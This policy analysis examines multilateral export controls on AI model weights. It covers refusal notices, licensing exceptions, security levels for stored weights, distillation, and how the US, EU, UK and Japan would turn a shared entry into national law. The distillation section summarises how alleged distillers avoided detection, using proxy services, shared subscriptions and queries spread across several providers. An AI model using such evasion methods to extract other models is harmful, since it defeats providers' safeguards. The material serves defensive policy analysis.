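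Both decisions are reasonable on the evidence each government had. What the Italians could have learned depends on the rule:

- **Ordinary Wassenaar item:** Italy eventually sees that Canada refused a license for Brazil. It doesn't see the company's name.
- **Sensitive Wassenaar item:** Canada must send a notice by 30 June that names the company and gives a reason. Italy can still approve the sale in August without calling Canada, as long as it tells the other members by 30 September.
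- **No-undercut rule:** Italy has to consult Canada before it decides. Canada can explain what it knows about the shareholder and the servers, and Italy can refuse, or approve the sale on condition that a secure data center holds the weights.

Consultation would probably change the outcome here because Italy did not know about the shareholder. If both governments had known and Italy had simply been less worried, consultation might have changed nothing.

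The Australia Group's wording would also leave several ways around the rule. The company could order through a sister company in Chile, which would count as a different buyer. The Canadian developer could withdraw its application after an official hinted at the answer, so that there was no refusal to report. Or the Italian developer could argue that its model has a different design and size and so is not the same item. A rule for models could close these gaps as follows:

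> A member notifies the others within 30 days if it refuses a license for 'weights', or if an exporter withdraws an application after officials have objected to it. The notice names the customer, its owners and the model, and gives reasons. For the next three years, any other member consults the refusing member before it licenses an essentially identical export, and the refusing member replies within 15 working days. Exports are essentially identical if the customers are the same or have a common owner, and both models reach a 'reference score' on the same test. These rules also apply to refusals under catch-all controls.

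The deadline for a reply stops a government from blocking a rival's sale by staying silent. Sharing refusal notices also has a drawback, because readers learn which buyers a government is watching and which models it considers dangerous. Wassenaar members send their notices to every other member, including Russia, which is another reason to use a smaller group for this part of the agreement.

### Standing permissions for trusted countries

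If members control each other's companies too tightly, the arrangement will lose support. The Australia Group lets each government decide which destinations have "consistently excellent" records and deserve faster licensing. That works less well for model weights, because a country could send a model to a partner that trusts more countries, and the partner could then send it to one the original exporter doesn't trust. Members would need either a common list of trusted destinations or a rule that the original exporter's conditions still apply when weights are re-exported.

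Governments have also used easier licensing to reward membership of a regime. In December 2023, for example, BIS lifted its chemical and biological controls on exports of specified pathogens and toxins to Australia Group members.

#### The exception for equivalent controls

In September 2024, the United States added quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items to its control list and created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). BIS describes it as permitting exports to and by countries that have adopted equivalent technical controls. Companies can send eligible items to listed countries, and between them, without an individual license. A state therefore gains easier access to American technology by controlling the same technology at home, and its exporters spend less time on American paperwork.

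Eligibility depends on both the item and the country. BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (last modified 2 December 2024) seems to be the current table. It covers 14 countries besides the United States: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia, Spain and the United Kingdom. Only Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom qualify for every item. Spain qualifies for quantum computers but not for the related software.

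The table is weaker evidence on whether the reward changes behavior. Seven countries already qualified for quantum computers when the exception took effect, so they had written their controls before there was anything to gain. Denmark, Finland and Japan qualified 11 days later, too soon to have designed new controls from scratch. The exception may have given some of the later countries a reason to finish sooner, but it mostly rewarded work that partners were already doing.

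The AI Diffusion Rule instead favored 18 named partners, listed in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). Thirteen of them also qualify for at least one item under the IEC exception. Belgium, Ireland, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan do not, while Slovenia qualifies under IEC but was not one of the 18. The IEC approach is fairer to countries that are not usual partners, because their governments can see what they have to do to qualify.

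#### Would it work for models?

The exception could not cover models today, because the United States has no entry for model weights and so no license requirement to waive. If the United States added such an entry, a partner could qualify by adopting the same one, as with quantum computers.

The reward would have to be something partners want. An exception for weights would help only the few organizations that need their own copy, unless the control also covered some hosted access. Allies care a great deal about access in general. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned Donald Trump that it would also hurt American companies if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to the National Law Review.

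Requiring only equivalent wording would also be too weak. IEC compares countries' technical controls, but a partner with an identical entry could still approve nearly every application and let customers keep weights on poorly protected servers. A version for models should add two conditions, the no-undercut rule and a minimum level of security for storage. The Commerce Department's second letter to Anthropic moved in that direction for companies. Reddie reports that it waived the license for a list of trusted partners because the secretary had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place." The letter did not include a standard that other companies could try to meet.

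### Reviewing thresholds and each other

The sample entry requires a review of its tests every six months, which is much faster than existing regimes work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began a fundamental review of its lists in 2010 and finished in 2013 with 54 agreed changes. Frontier training compute would grow 64-fold during a review that long if it kept its recent pace. After the review, the Nuclear Suppliers Group set up a permanent group of technical experts, which meets when another committee refers a question to it. Experts on AI models would need a standing duty to run tests and propose new scores without waiting for a referral.

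Members should also review how they use the list. Wassenaar members promised in the 1990s to "discuss and compare national practices at a later stage" for the most sensitive items. Licensing and enforcement experts from the Nuclear Suppliers Group meet regularly, though they take no collective decisions on applications. Governments could make these discussions more concrete by each assessing the same ten invented applications every year and comparing their answers. If one member approved nine and another approved three, they would learn where their criteria differ without revealing any real customer.

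A text that depends on expert discussion in such reviews will not work well if the United States, which has the most frontier developers, does not send its experts. SIPRI notes that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut staff contact with foreign governments.

### Enforcing a control on a file

Exporting model weights leaves no customs record. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second business connection, and an employee can carry it abroad on a pocket-sized drive.

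Authorities therefore have to look for evidence inside companies. According to SIPRI, they rely on specialized audits that use digital forensics, while exporters depend on good access controls and internal compliance programs. For a developer, this means recording every copy of the weights, everyone who can decrypt them and every large transfer out of the system. The company should store these logs where the people named in them cannot edit them. It should also keep a digital fingerprint of each file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so an investigator who finds a suspicious model also has to compare the weights directly.

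The exporting government can inspect a foreign customer only if the customer agrees. A license should therefore require the customer to keep the same logs and let inspectors see them, remotely or on site. If the customer's own government objects, the exporting government has good reason to refuse the license.

The Australia Group expects members to create legal penalties for breaking the rules and to be willing to use them. In the letter of June 2026, the Commerce Department threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, and the company switched off both models the same day. Enforcement was easy in that case because the department was dealing with one well-known company that wanted to comply. SIPRI points out that some companies and researchers may not realize that they are exporters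 at all. These probably include small firms that fine-tune open models and keep the results private, which the government may not know about and so could not warn by letter.

### Protecting weights from theft

Because thieves do not apply for licenses, export controls can help prevent the theft of controlled weights only indirectly, by making sure that everyone who lawfully holds the weights protects them well.

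The nuclear regime offers a precedent. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2011) required countries seeking the most sensitive technology to commit to agreed standards of physical protection based on international guidance. In 2013 the group added a reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations, so suppliers no longer had to invent a standard for each sale.

For model weights, the nearest thing to a common scale comes from RAND, an American research organization. In 2024 its researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

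| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs |
| **2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| **3** | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| **4** | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| **5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and strengthening the interfaces through which staff use the model. The highest security levels call for more drastic steps, such as completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them.

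Developers and governments have since adopted some of these ideas. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, included a limit on output rates. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections aimed mainly at attackers who do not work for states. These include two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. A thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their original size needs only a quarter of the time to copy them out under a rate cap, so regulators should base the cap on the smallest version that still works well.

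Members could write one of RAND's security levels into their licenses. Level 3 is a reasonable minimum for any controlled model. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws will attract foreign intelligence services, which is a reason to require level 4. However, few customers could meet level 4, and requiring level 5 would amount to a ban. Members would also need to agree on how to measure compliance, because RAND defines its levels by the attackers a data center should be able to stop, and two assessors could disagree about whether the same data center would stop them. An annual assessment by an approved outside firm, which the AI Diffusion Rule required, would help.

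However, a license condition applies only to exported weights, and the original copies usually stay in the developer's country. Requiring level 4 of a bank in Brazil would make little sense if the developer in California operated at level 2. Members should apply the same standard to their own developers, and most would need to use domestic security law to do so. They could also promise to report thefts to each other within days. If stolen weights appeared online, cloud hosts in every member country would then know which file to refuse under the clause on unlicensed publication.

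### Distillation

Distillation gets around both licensing and storage rules because no weights change hands. On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and reports that they have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

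According to the agencies, the companies hid behind proxy services known as "transfer stations," shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and spread their requests across several providers so that no provider would see the whole pattern. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only a few days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot released Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data within weeks, and a worldwide license requirement in the middle of that period did not prevent it.

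#### The reply that everyone does it

The agencies call distillation a "legitimate and useful technique." When US Commerce Department officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Some American executives also see it as standard practice. In Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*, Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks called learning from rivals "par for the course" and compared it to carmakers examining each other's engines. Databricks does not distill models whose terms prohibit it.

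The reply is sound on the technique but does not address the complaint about false identities and broken terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, but distillation is not illegal in itself, and a breach of contract is normally a matter for the company rather than an export control authority.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among others, including better engineering and data. The American view probably overstates its importance, because distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. But distillation could still pass on one dangerous skill, which matters more for export controls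 than a model's overall quality.

#### What members could do about it

A volume limit on hosted access, like the one in the sample definition of export, would miss some distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. Asia Financial reports that fewer than a million samples can greatly improve a smaller model. If each answer is about 1,000 tokens long, a million answers total a billion tokens, which a large customer service company might use in its normal work. A limit low enough to stop distillation would therefore restrict many legitimate businesses, and a higher one would work only if providers could link accounts belonging to the same customer.

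The agencies recommend that providers look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum usage, or a subscription that produces far more traffic than one person could. They also suggest subtly degrading the answers given to suspected distillers. An innocent customer could then receive worse answers without knowing why. Providers that are fairly sure an account is being used for distillation should close it and offer an appeal.

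Their third recommendation is for model providers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to share intelligence. This would serve the same purpose as a refusal notice, since a customer banned by one provider can otherwise open an account with a competitor the same day. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies want allied nations to take part too. Sharing such warnings might conflict with privacy or competition law, so members could give companies legal protection for doing so. They could also extend their own consultation rule to customers that a provider has banned for distillation.

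China's position may be less fixed than the July talks suggested. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection of those models' answers. An answer from Beijing would give other governments a definition to negotiate over.

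## Turning a shared text into national law

Members can consult each other about refused exports only if each already has a license requirement. To turn an agreed entry into such a requirement, the United States needs a Commerce Department rule, the European Union needs a delegated act, the United Kingdom needs regulations, and Japan needs cabinet and ministerial orders.

### The United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American text in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Outsiders have few ways to stop a rule. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to take public comments before a rule takes effect, so it often issues an interim final rule and takes comments afterwards, as it did for the Wassenaar decisions of December 2022. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual-Use Export Controls Updated*, that rule changed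 14 entries from 18 October 2023, and BIS asked for comments on a related license exception by 4 December. Congress can undo a rule by passing a law, but the president can veto that law.

BIS can adopt an agreed package in parts. After the December 2021 plenary, it issued a separate rule for just four technologies, including software for designing the most advanced chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*). It can also change its own entries at very short notice. A rule due for publication on 9 April 2026 moved a deadline in a note to the AI chip entry from 13 April to the end of the year (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)).

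BIS also grants the licenses and decides which destinations need one. In January 2026, it made commercial drones that can fly for less than an hour easier to export to most Wassenaar members, because foreign companies sell similar drones widely (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*). The United States did not need other members' agreement to make this change.

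National entries, which a country adopts without its partners, are routine. The entry for model weights, 4E091, was one. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) describes another example, a temporary rule that requires a license to export tungsten scrap and shredded lithium-ion batteries. The United States could therefore adopt an entry on weights by itself, and drop it just as easily.

### The European Union

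Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) is the common control list, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission amends the annex through a delegated act, a legal instrument that fills in details of a law under powers granted by that law. Article 17 limits the amendments to what the member states have committed to control, including, for the 500 series, commitments made outside consensus.

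Before adopting an act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, then have two months to object, and either can extend the period by two more. An objection from either stops the whole act, including entries that nobody disputes.

According to dates in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), list updates since 2021 have appeared in the EU's Official Journal nine to thirteen weeks after adoption. An act of May 2022 that removed Russia from the EU's general export authorizations appeared the day after adoption, because the regulation has an urgent procedure for removing destinations. That procedure does not cover new list entries, so even for an alarming model, an entry on AI models would have to wait out the objection period unless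 Parliament and the Council both said early that they would not object.

The Commission received the power to amend the list for five years from 9 September 2021, with automatic renewal unless Parliament or the Council opposed it at least three months before the end. According to Mondaq (2026), the Commission adopted the 2026 update on 14 September, five days into the new period. It was due to report to both institutions nine months before the old period ended, but the report is dated 24 July 2026. The renewal probably stands, since the regulation makes it depend only on the absence of opposition, but a company challenging an entry in court might still cite the late report.

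The list also has to mean the same thing in every official language. In June 2026 the European Commission prepared a correction to eight language versions of the regulation. In Swedish, an entry on chipmaking equipment had named the wrong type of filter since the 2025 update, which changed what the entry covered. Drafters of an entry on model weights should watch for similar mistakes, such as a lost superscript that turns 10^26 into 1,026.

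#### Licenses and national entries

The authority of the member state where the exporter is established grants the license, which is then valid throughout the EU. Before approving an export, the authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical one and, if so, consult that state. If that state does not reply within ten working days, the EU treats the two transactions as not essentially identical. The consulting state can approve the export even if the other state objects, but it must explain its decision to the other member states.

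Article 14 has a stronger rule for items located in another member state. Suppose a French developer keeps copies of its weights on servers in Ireland and Sweden and applies in Paris to send them to Kenya. If the rule covers those copies, France would have to consult Ireland and Sweden, and an objection from either would bind it. The rule makes sense for a machine, which is in one place, but authorities would have to decide whether to apply it to every stored copy of a file. If they did, a developer would have a reason to keep its weights in one country.

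Under Article 9, a member state can add its own entries for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the other member states, and the Commission publishes all the national lists together, most recently in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). Under Article 10, if one state lists an item, an exporter in another state needs a license for it once the exporter's own authority has warned that the item may be meant for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

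One EU government could therefore put model weights on a national list without waiting for the Commission, and the other 26 member states could then rely on that entry to restrict particular exports. The same government could also adopt extra measures on matters such as brokering and technical assistance. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) lists those that member states have taken.

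### The United Kingdom

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the EU's previous dual-use regulation, number 428/2009, as domestic law. Ministers now amend that regulation and the Export Control Order 2008 by making new regulations. As with most British regulations, Parliament can reject these but cannot amend them. The Export Control Joint Unit, part of the business department, publishes the changes and handles license applications.

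The United Kingdom can write national entries freely and has used them to act before its neighbors. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025) announced new technical limits for one of them, PL9013, which covered the chips most suitable for training AI. The limits were due to take effect in regulations that came into force on 20 May 2025, according to the unit's *NTE 2025/13* (2025). The EU adopted similar controls that autumn. The British government then moved its own emerging-technology entries from the 2008 Order into the main list and adopted the EU's 500-series label for them, according to the unit's *NTE 2025/29* (2025). Global Sanctions' *UK amends export control regulations* (2025) notes that the old numbers remain for reference. A national entry on model weights could follow the same course, starting as a UK control and later taking a shared number.

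EU export controls apply directly in Northern Ireland. The new EU list took effect there on 15 November 2025, and Great Britain followed on 16 December (Export Control Joint Unit, *NTE 2025/30*, 2025). For a month, companies in Belfast and Glasgow had to check their products against different lists.

British exporters can often avoid applying for a license for each shipment. On 25 June 2026 the government introduced a standing license for dual-use exports to low-risk destinations, including the EU, the United States and Japan (Baker McKenzie's *UK Introduces New Open General Export Licence for Dual-Use Items* (2026)). It replaced two older licenses and covers more countries. If the government let model weights qualify, a British developer could send them to Tokyo without seeking individual approval.

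### Japan

Japan's export controls have several layers. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, passed by parliament, creates the license requirement. Two cabinet orders list the controlled items: the Export Trade Control Order covers goods, and the Foreign Exchange Order covers technology. Ministerial ordinances set the specifications, and circulars from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) explain how to interpret them. METI drafts changes to the rules and grants the licenses. Exporters of goods apply to the METI minister under the *Regulations for Export Trade Control* (Japanese Law Translation, 2026).

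The public may comment on a draft for about a month, and the Cabinet then approves the order. Nobody outside the government can formally block it. In the 2025 round, METI took comments from 4 September to 3 October. The Cabinet approved the order on 11 November, the government published it on 14 November, and the list changes took effect on 14 February 2026 (METI, *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade*, 2025).

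METI attributed the three new entries in that round to agreements in the international regimes. But Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan Export Trade Control Order Amendments (October 2026)*, writes that two of them, which cover certain metal powders and equipment containing large programmable chips, were not Wassenaar decisions. Hamamoto, who first made the same mistake, cites CISTEC, Japan's export control information center, for this. CISTEC links at least the metal powders to an official report of April 2024, which recommended starting controls with allies when a regime cannot agree. Japan can clearly add entries of its own, though it may describe them as multilateral.

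The entry on programmable chips also shows how much of the law can be in guidance rather than in the entry. The ordinance sets a limit of 1,800,000 on a measure of a board's capacity, and a METI circular explains how to calculate that measure. In the circular's example, two chips with 150,000 units and six inputs each together reach the limit exactly. Chips on one board count together, but under a later set of questions and answers, only the largest board counts when several are sold together. A training compute threshold would raise a similar question about adding up separate training runs. If members leave the counting rules out of the entry, each government will write its own.

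Japan also has a reporting requirement, which is lighter than a license. Since December 2024, companies have had to report to METI before they provide certain technologies abroad, and METI can extend the list by notice, without a Cabinet decision. It added magnets, solar cells and other technologies in August 2026. METI could use this scheme to monitor exports of model weights while other governments were still negotiating an entry.

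### How long the decisions took

Regime decisions of 2025 entered EU law on 20 November 2026, more than eleven months after Wassenaar's December plenary. The delay varied between changes because, according to the National Law Review, the update drew on regime lists dated from September 2025 to April 2026. The Australia Group and the other regimes meet on different schedules from Wassenaar's.

The Commission's adoption came about nine months after the December plenary, and the objection period and publication took about nine more weeks. Starting the draft earlier would therefore help much more than shortening the objection period.

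| System | Date of an earlier update | Time after the Wassenaar plenary | Decisions of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 18 October 2023, for the decisions of December 2022 | About 10 months | No implementing rule seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026 |
| **European Union** | 15 November 2025, for the decisions of 2024 | About 11 months | In force since 20 November 2026 |
| **United Kingdom** | 16 December 2025, following the EU's update | About 12 months | In force in Northern Ireland through EU law; no regulations for Great Britain seem to have appeared |
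| **Japan** | 14 February 2026, in its yearly revision | About 14 months | Draft; comments closed on 18 November 2026 |

The EU's 2025 update included the regimes' 2024 decisions (University of Liège, 2025). The British and Japanese updates made many of the same changes but also others, so their delays are approximate.

Japan's draft of October 2026 seems to correspond to the latest round. It would remove underwater lighting equipment from its control list, as the EU did, and add 3D-printing equipment for making explosive devices, which the EU added without consensus in the regimes. Hamamoto estimates, based on the previous year's timing, that the Japanese changes will take effect around February 2027. In the United States, Miller & Chevalier expected more rules in the second half of 2026 (*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026), but the AI rules that followed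 dealt with chips and remote access.

For model weights, differences between members' start dates may matter more than the total delay, because a developer could send a file from its office in the last country to start its controls. A single start date would prevent this, as it would for publication. Companies could meet such a date more easily if members accepted applications early, as Japan's METI did for newly listed items from 15 December 2025, two months before the requirement began.

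### The same entry applied to four acts

Even when countries adopt identical control-list wording, its effect depends on how each legal system defines an export. The comparison below is the author's own analysis, and no authority has ruled on these cases.

Suppose all four systems adopt the same entry for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and class them as technology. They do not agree on a common definition of export. A developer in each system has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and has no reason to suspect any military use. It does four things:

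- It copies the weights to servers that it rents in Kenya, where only its own staff can open them.
- It sells a Kenyan company access to the model through an API, while the weights stay on servers at home.
- It hires an Indian engineer, who moves to its head office and works with the weights there.
- It fine-tunes the model for a Kenyan bank, using another 10^24 operations, and sends the bank the new weights.

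| Act | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying to Kenya** | License. Settled: § 734.13(a)(1) | License. Settled: Articles 2(2)(d) and 3(1) | License. Settled: Articles 2(2)(iii) and 3(1) | Perhaps none. Judgment: Article 25(1) and (3) |
| **Hosted access** | Probably none. Judgment: §§ 734.13 and 734.15 | Probably none. Judgment: Article 2(2)(d) | Probably none. Judgment: Article 2(2)(iii) | Unclear. Judgment: Article 25(1) |
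| **Foreign engineer** | License. Settled: § 734.13(a)(2) | None. Settled: Article 2(2)(d) | None. Settled: Article 2(2)(iii) | Usually none. Settled for most engineers: Article 25(1) |
| **Fine-tuned model** | Probably a license. Judgment: § 734.13(a)(1) and the entry | Probably a license. Judgment: Article 2(2)(d) and the entry | Probably a license. Judgment: Article 2(2)(iii) and the entry | Probably a license. Judgment: Article 25(1) and the entry |

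The US provisions are in the Export Administration Regulations, the EU's in Regulation 2021/821, the UK's in the retained Regulation 428/2009, and Japan's in the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The law settles seven of the 16 cells.

#### Copying the weights

The EU counts any electronic transmission of technology to a "destination" outside its customs territory as an export, even if nobody receives it. The older EU text that the United Kingdom kept has nearly the same wording. The preamble to the EU regulation suggests general licenses or common interpretations for transmissions to a cloud, to reduce paperwork for exporters and officials. Until one of these covers model weights, a developer needs an ordinary license to send them to a cloud abroad.

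Japan's Article 25 concerns transactions intended to provide listed technology in a foreign country or to a non-resident. A developer that sends a file to its own locked server abroad may not be providing it to anyone. That would change if the data center's operator or a local partner could open the file. METI would probably settle this in a circular, which it can issue much faster than parliament can amend the act.

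#### Selling hosted access

The American cell is uncertain because BIS's old opinions on cloud services conflict with the position the Commerce Department took in June 2026.

In the EU and the United Kingdom, an export includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people abroad. A customer in Kenya who queries a model remotely gets answers but never has the weights, so the better reading is that the developer has not made the listed technology available. The case for requiring a license would be stronger if the drafters had classed weights as software rather than technology, because people normally use software without seeing its code. The national authorities in the 27 EU member states would each interpret the phrase for themselves unless the Commission and the Council issued common guidelines.

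A European regulator could also treat a hosted model as technical assistance, which the regulation defines to include advice and "any other technical service." But such assistance normally needs a license only if a catch-all control applies.

Japanese law is harder to predict because "providing" technology could include letting a customer use it. That is broader than the American term "release," which requires someone to learn something from the item.

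#### Hiring the engineer

National rules differ most on the most ordinary of the four acts, giving a newly hired foreign engineer access to the weights. An American developer needs a license before the engineer can open them. In Paris or London, the engineer can start on the first day because nothing leaves the territory. Narrower rules could still matter. The EU controls some technical assistance to residents of other countries who are in the EU temporarily, and the United Kingdom controls some transfers inside the country if they are for weapons of mass destruction. Neither rule would normally apply to an engineer who had moved there to live.

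Under Japanese law, the license requirement depends on the recipient's residency rather than nationality. A foreigner employed at an office in Japan generally counts as a resident, so the developer needs no license. Since May 2022, however, METI has treated residents as non-residents if a foreign government or organization has strong influence over them, for example through a contract or large payments. An engineer who kept a paid post at an Indian state laboratory might fall under that rule, and the employer would have to judge whether the tie was strong enough.

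But if the engineer goes home to Mumbai for a month and logs in from there to open the weights, that would be an export from the EU or the United Kingdom, and probably from Japan too.

#### Sending the fine-tuned model

Sending the new weights to the bank is an export everywhere, but it is uncertain whether they fall under the entry. If an authority adds the fine-tuning to the original training, the total is 2.01 × 10^26 operations and the model is controlled. If it counts only the operations that produced the new version, the total is 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold. The first interpretation is much better, because the new model depends on the original training and differs only slightly from the old one. But it remains an interpretation unless the members adopt the counting notes together with the entry, as in 4E091.

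A second difference appears when the bank passes the model to a company in Tanzania. Under American law this is a re-export, and the bank needs an American license. The EU regulation also uses the word "re-export," but there it means sending foreign goods back out of the EU. The European authority can influence the bank only through the conditions of the original license and the bank's written statement about how it will use the model. The United Kingdom has the same gap, and Japan also depends largely on promises from the buyer. If a shared text used "re-export" without defining it, the word would therefore mean different things in the United States and the EU.

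#### Changing the definition of export

The members could remove most of this uncertainty by adopting a common definition of export along with the entry. In the EU, that would take much more work than adding the entry, because the Commission's delegated power covers only the annexes to the regulation, and the definition of export is in Article 2. Parliament and the Council would both have to pass a new law to change it, and the current regulation took more than four and a half years from proposal to adoption.

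Notes to the entry could help, because they are part of Annex I. A note could exclude ordinary hosted access from the control or specify how to count fine-tuning. But it could not make hosted access an export if Article 2 does not already cover it, so an agreement to license some hosted use would bind American companies long before European ones. The Commission has to evaluate the whole regulation between September 2026 and September 2028, and governments that want a new Article 2 could ask for it then.

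## A precedent: the 2013 controls on intrusion software

Wassenaar members have already agreed on one control for software that both attackers and defenders use, and states have had thirteen years to apply it differently. The plenary adopted the control at its meeting in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2013 (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2013). The new entries cover systems and technology for "intrusion software," meaning software that gets past a computer's defenses.

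*Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) traces concern about spyware exports to reports after the Arab Spring of 2011 that Western companies had supplied spyware to governments accused of serious human rights violations. According to the Export Law Blog, the United Kingdom proposed the control list entry on intrusion software. *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* (Omanovic, 2013) quotes the British term for what the entry targeted, "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)." Omanovic took this to mean the malware that governments use to copy data from a device and take control of it.

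### A definition that fitted ordinary security work

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces the agreed definition of intrusion software, which is software "specially designed" or modified "to avoid detection" by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures." The software must also extract or change data, or alter the way a program normally runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Notes to the definition exclude debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices.

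Members listed the equipment and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop it, but not intrusion software itself. A spyware company therefore needed a license to export the console that police officers use to control infected phones, but nobody needed one to carry an infected phone across a border.

The entry on technology was a problem for security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves it is real by writing an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw. Many exploits have to get past the device's protections and run instructions from outside, so they fit the definition of intrusion software. If the researcher then explains privately to a software maker abroad how the exploit works, the explanation looks like technology for developing intrusion software. Publishing the same explanation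 would have been exempt, even though criminals could then read it.

Penetration testing companies had a similar difficulty. They attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, and their tools generate and deliver exploits much as a criminal's do. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the entry implicitly involved software flaws and exploits, which governments had not regulated before.

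Early readers disagreed about how serious this was. The Export Law Blog found the wording somewhat narrower than it had first expected. According to an analysis on the website of IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, the controls "suffer from overly broad definitions" and could cover more products than intended unless governments clarified them. The IFEX analysis deserves attention because such groups wanted controls on spyware and had no products to sell.

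### Europe adopted the text and the United States asked about it

The EU took the entries into law without a separate debate. The European Commission included them in its yearly list update, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1382/2014*, which was adopted on 22 October 2014 and came into force on 31 December. King's College London's *EU control list of dual-use items has been comprehensively updated* (2015) counts some 400 changes in that update, from regime decisions of 2011, 2012 and 2013.

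Israel, which is not a member, adopted the controls faster. Its export control law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated," according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, so new entries apply there at once.

American officials first indicated that their rule would appear in September 2014, but on 20 May 2015 BIS published only a proposal. It asked for comments, though the law did not require it to, and said it did not know what effect the rule would have.

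The proposal went well beyond copying the entries. Exporters would have needed a license for every destination except Canada, and almost no license exceptions would have applied. BIS stated that the entries covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation" of computers. It would normally have refused applications for tools that could exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Applicants would also have had to hand over source code on request. Unlike most European security companies, American ones would have needed a license under the deemed-export rule before a foreign researcher in their own offices could work on unpublished exploits. BIS planned to review some applications favorably, such as those for American subsidiaries in most countries, and to issue broad licenses to certain kinds of customers.

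BIS received almost 300 comments, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022). Many said the entries were broader than their drafters intended and described the items inaccurately. Others objected to the licensing burden on legitimate business or warned that the control on technology could cripple security research. Members of Congress and academics also raised concerns. BIS never put the proposal into force.

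### The repair of 2017

The United States went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text, as the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) explains. BIS could have written a milder national rule instead, but that would have left every other member with the faulty wording.

In December 2017 the members published their changes. They narrowed the entries on equipment and software to tools for "command and control," which describes a spyware operator's console better than the original wording did. They excluded software that only provides basic updates, as well as technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw so that someone can fix it) or for responding to a cyber incident.

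The definition of intrusion software did not change. Bromley and Maletta point out that the new notes do not explicitly exclude penetration-testing tools or exploits, and that some governments seem to use the entries to control the more advanced ones. These governments may have good reason, since attackers can also use some of those tools. But a tool maker still has to ask each government which products it considers advanced.

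The EU adopted the changes in a regulation of 10 October 2018, according to the European Commission. The United States followed three years later, when BIS issued an interim rule on 21 October 2021. BIS postponed the rule's start from January to 7 March 2022 and published the final version on 26 May 2022.

| | Original 2013 entries in force | Repaired 2017 text in law |
|---|---|---|
| **Israel** | At once, by reference to the current list | At once, by the same reference |
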